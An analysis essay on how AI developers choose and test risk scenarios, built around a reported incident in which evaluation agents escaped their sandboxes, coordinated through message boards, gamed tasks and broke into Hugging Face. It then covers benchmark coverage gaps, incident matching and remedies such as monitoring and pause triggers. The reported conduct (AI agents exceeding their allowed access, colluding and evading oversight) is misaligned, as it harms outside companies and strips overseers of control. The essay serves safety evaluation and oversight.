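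#### Was the failure in selection, testing or containment?

OpenAI had already raised concerns in its 2025 framework about autonomous models that bypass sandboxing, the isolation meant to contain these agents.

The reports provide the clearest evidence of a containment failure. The agents used previously unknown flaws to leave their test environments. OpenAI had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but did not run it on these evaluations. Staff had also seen warning signs since late May but had not permanently stopped the activity. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that OpenAI missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

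ExploitGym arguably succeeded in measuring what the models could do, but OpenAI had no test of how likely a model was to attack systems outside its task, and built one only afterwards.

It is harder to show that the selection was at fault. OpenAI had left long-range autonomy in a research category, so it had no duty to measure it before each release. However, the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, and it is unclear from the reports whether tracking the risk would have led to different precautions in July. The reports support the narrower criticism that OpenAI had named the danger but had not accounted for it in how it ran its own cyber evaluations. A written scenario set in those evaluations would have prompted someone to ask which safeguards were running there.

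Even this conclusion relies heavily on OpenAI's own account. METR mainly studied the week from 7 to 13 July, and its review did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's response. OpenAI is still reviewing how it handled the early signs. Anthropic has also reported evidence that its models broke into real-world systems during evaluations.

### Harms that combine two domains belong to neither

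Several people at OpenAI saw parts of the problem before the breach. The technical report gives this sequence:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had put an internal service out of action, responders found that someone or something had taken control of it. They repaired the service, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.
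- On 8 July, agents created a new message board. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

The leaders of the July response did not realise how significant the messages between agents were. They saw the episode only as a security problem, so staff repaired the faulty service. Someone who also knew that the models had been looking for ways to communicate and cheat might have worried that they would try again. OpenAI says that such behaviour does not always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories".

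Researchers' classifications have the same difficulty. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of AI agents into ten categories. The breach would fit at least three of them, because the agents gamed their tasks, colluded with each other and escaped human oversight.

One argument for testing domains separately is that a combined harm still depends on abilities from individual domains, so good tests in each should catch it. Testing every combination would also be expensive, since eight domains form 28 pairs. Separate testing works reasonably well for a model's abilities. For example, OpenAI's cyber team was already measuring the hacking skills that the agents used.

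When each team has its own threshold, testing can miss risks that span several teams. Suppose a fraud requires the attacker to talk an employee into granting access and then to steal money through the company's systems. A model raises the chance that the persuasion succeeds from 10 to 20 per cent, and the chance that the theft succeeds from 20 to 40 per cent. The chance that the whole fraud succeeds quadruples, from 2 to 8 per cent. If the persuasion team and the cyber team each flag a model only when it triples the chance of success, neither will flag this one. A developer can cover such risks with limited extra work by writing just one or two combined scenarios and making a named person responsible for each.

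### Test-building effort gathers where tests already exist

Improving an existing test is easier than creating the first one for a neglected risk. Researchers can reuse the questions and compare their results with published scores, and developers already know how to run the test. Over time, some risks may accumulate thousands of test questions while others have none.

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, measured this imbalance against the EU Code of Practice. They used public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to identify the benchmarks these companies commonly report. They chose five of those and added a newer one, for a total of 194,955 questions. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies listed in the Code. The researchers then tried three language models as classifiers and used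 the one that agreed best with the experts to label every question. Finally, they decided which capabilities and tendencies were relevant to each of the Code's four specified risks, because the Code does not match them.

| Risk in the EU Code | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the most direct capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
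| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on these weapons |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive hacking |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

The figure of 88.2 per cent overstates how well manipulation is covered. Most of the questions behind it are on hallucination (104,640) and discriminatory bias (56,249). Many of the hallucination questions are ordinary exam questions, which count because a wrong answer is treated as a false statement. The figure is also a sum of five categories, so a question in two of them counts twice. Loss of control has the same problem on a smaller scale. Of its 844 questions, 813 concern misalignment with human intent, and most of these test knowledge of ethical theories.

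The study has several limits:

- It covers only six benchmarks. It leaves out tests from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, although its own survey lists OpenAI and Anthropic as users of them.
- It does not include confidential tests, which is where developers do much of their work on weapons and hacking.
- The chosen classifier missed about a quarter of the capability labels that the experts had assigned. The zeros could therefore hide a few questions, though hardly thousands.
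- The number of questions is a poor measure of effort. A simulated attack on a whole network might count as one item, yet it reveals far more about cyber offence than 31 multiple-choice questions.

In a later review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu and colleagues found that 170 (81 per cent) test only for known risks with predetermined triggers. Just two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Only 72 state which risks they leave out, so anyone using one of the others has to work out its gaps themselves.

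Coverage is somewhat better for AI agents. Li and colleagues found 40 benchmarks of agents' safety, published between 2023 and early 2026, that together touch most of their ten risk categories. They warn, however, that counting benchmarks often overstates how deeply a risk has been tested. The field also concentrates on dangers that come from outside the agent, such as malicious instructions, and pays less attention to those that arise within it. The researchers ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models consistently, with agreement of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four benchmarks is a small sample, but a developer that tests with just one of them should not assume that another would give the same result.

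Some concentration in public tests is reasonable, because hallucination affects almost everyone who uses a model and publishing test questions about weapons could help attackers. The imbalance is therefore weak evidence about what any one developer tests privately. To find gaps in its coverage, a developer has to examine its own tests.

### How to check coverage

The developer should first make a table of every hazard on the broad list and the tests that give evidence about it. It should distinguish direct from indirect evidence and count a test only if a bad result could change a decision. The table can also include the hours spent on each hazard. Here is a small invented example with 2,000 hours of testing.

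| Hazard | Direct test | Indirect evidence | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners make a known biological agent | Trial with novices | Troubleshooting questions | 900 |
| Criminals break into a company's network | Simulated network | Hacking challenges | 700 |
| The model disables its monitors | Tampering test | None | 250 |
| Criminals automate scam calls | Scam requests | None | 100 |
| The model encourages users' harmful decisions | None | User ratings | 50 |
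| The model attacks an outside company during a test | None | Simulated network | 0 |
| Copies of the model coordinate without permission | None | None | 0 |
| Staff lose the skill to check the model's work | None | None | 0 |

Coverage is 50 per cent (4 out of 8) if only direct tests count, and 75 per cent if indirect evidence counts too. The developer should report both figures, because the difference shows how much the developer relies on weak evidence. OpenAI's row for sycophancy, for example, might have listed user ratings as indirect evidence, but those ratings turned out to be misleading.

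The first two hazards take up 80 per cent of the testing time. That is not necessarily wrong, and equal shares would be a poor goal, because a trial with human participants takes much longer than a set of scam requests and the hazards may differ greatly in severity. The tally of hours is most useful for finding hazards whose share of the time is far below their share of the estimated risk, and hazards with no hours. For each of those, the developer should add time or record why it has not.

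#### Comparing scenarios with past incidents

The table can only show gaps in hazards that someone has listed. To find hazards missing from the list, the developer collects serious incidents from its own records and from other companies, and two people independently decide whether each one matches a reference scenario. They need to agree in advance on what counts as a match. For example, the Hugging Face breach would match a scenario about criminals exploiting unknown software flaws if only the method had to match, but not if the actor and setting did too. The stricter rule is better because the actor and setting affect which tests and safeguards a developer needs.

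Suppose that 8 of 20 serious incidents match a scenario. The match rate, p, is 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4, or 40 per cent. With n = 20 incidents and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the Wilson formula gives the interval

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

which runs from about 22 to 61 per cent. The developer can be fairly confident that its scenarios miss more than a third of the kinds of incident that people record, but it can't say much more than that. It would need about 90 incidents to narrow the interval to 10 percentage points on either side. The formula also assumes that the incidents are independent. If five of the 20 came from the same faulty test environment, the true uncertainty would be larger.

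The 12 incidents that don't match a scenario are more useful than the percentage. If seven of them involve a model acting on its own inside the company, the developer knows which scenario to write next. The developer should also check whether its tests would have given any warning of the eight incidents that do match, since a scenario can describe an incident correctly and still have a poor test.

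#### Why incidents say little about rare catastrophes

Scenarios with a high match rate can still be inadequate, because the worst events are largely absent from the records. Suppose that small incidents happen 20 times a year and cost $1 million each, while a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and would cost $10 billion. The expected damage per year is $20 million from small incidents and $100 million from the catastrophe. Yet three years of records would contain about 60 small incidents and, with a probability of 97 per cent (0.99³), no catastrophe. A developer that chose its scenarios from such records would prepare only for the small incidents, which account for a sixth of the expected damage.

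Three years without a catastrophe are very weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 60 per cent a year, three years in a row would pass without one about 6 per cent of the time (0.4³). Past records also cover older, less capable models.

Near misses help fill this gap if the developer asks what would have happened had one more safeguard failed. Developers still need to reason about possible paths to harm, as nuclear analysts did when they saw the danger of small leaks before Three Mile Island.

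### Remedies and what they cost

A developer could reserve a tenth of its testing hours, or 200 of the 2,000 in the example, for open-ended testing, in which experts explore a model without a fixed list of questions. This takes scarce specialists away from planned tests, and their findings are hard to compare between models. Developers can automate part of the work. Yu and colleagues point to studies in which researchers discovered unexpected behaviour by having language models write new tests or by letting many agents interact. But OpenAI's experts did notice that something was wrong with GPT-4o, so extra hours would not have helped unless their concerns could also delay the launch. A developer that lets experts' concerns delay a launch has to accept that some delays will be due to false alarms.

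Outsiders should choose some of the scenarios, because they have less reason to avoid awkward risks and may know about actors or settings that the company's staff overlook. The METR investigation gives a rough idea of the resources needed, although it examined a known incident and did not choose scenarios. The three researchers spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI, whose staff also had to collect data and answer questions during a busy period. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except in cases marked in the text. A developer loses much of the benefit if it also decides which hazards the outsiders may consider. They should see the whole hazard list, including the rejected entries, and choose at least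 one scenario without the developer's approval.

Replacing some scenarios each year moves effort towards neglected risks and makes it harder for a developer to train its models, even unintentionally, to do well on familiar tests. But it also makes results from different years harder to compare, and new tests can take months to build. A developer with six scenarios might keep four permanently and replace two each year, choosing the new ones from the empty rows of its coverage table. It should not drop a scenario just because models keep passing it, since a later model may fail it.

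**Monitoring after release** suits diffuse harms, which only become visible across many users. It revealed the problem with GPT-4o within days, but only after users had experienced it. Monitoring also raises computing costs, by roughly a fifth for training and evaluation according to OpenAI's estimate.

Monitoring has to cover internal use as well, because a harm like the July breach can happen before release. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may overstate what monitoring would have achieved in July, because the company has since improved its monitors with hindsight.

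In both of OpenAI's incidents, someone noticed a problem early, but no rule required the company to stop. Setting fixed triggers for review in advance addresses this. Under OpenAI's new procedure, if responders to one of the most severe alerts can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A rule like this would have had several chances to work before July, since an internal team saw the first signs more than six weeks before the breach.

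A developer also needs triggers that reopen the hazard list, because stopping one evaluation does not correct a poor selection of scenarios. Examples are a serious incident that matches no scenario, a model that leaves its test environment, or a similar event at another company. If such triggers fire once a month and each review takes three people two days, the reviews take 72 person-days a year, not counting any pauses. OpenAI reports that its response to the breach caused significant expense and research delays. Triggers are still probably the best remedy to adopt first, because they use warnings a developer already has, while most of the other remedies require gathering new information that it might also ignore.
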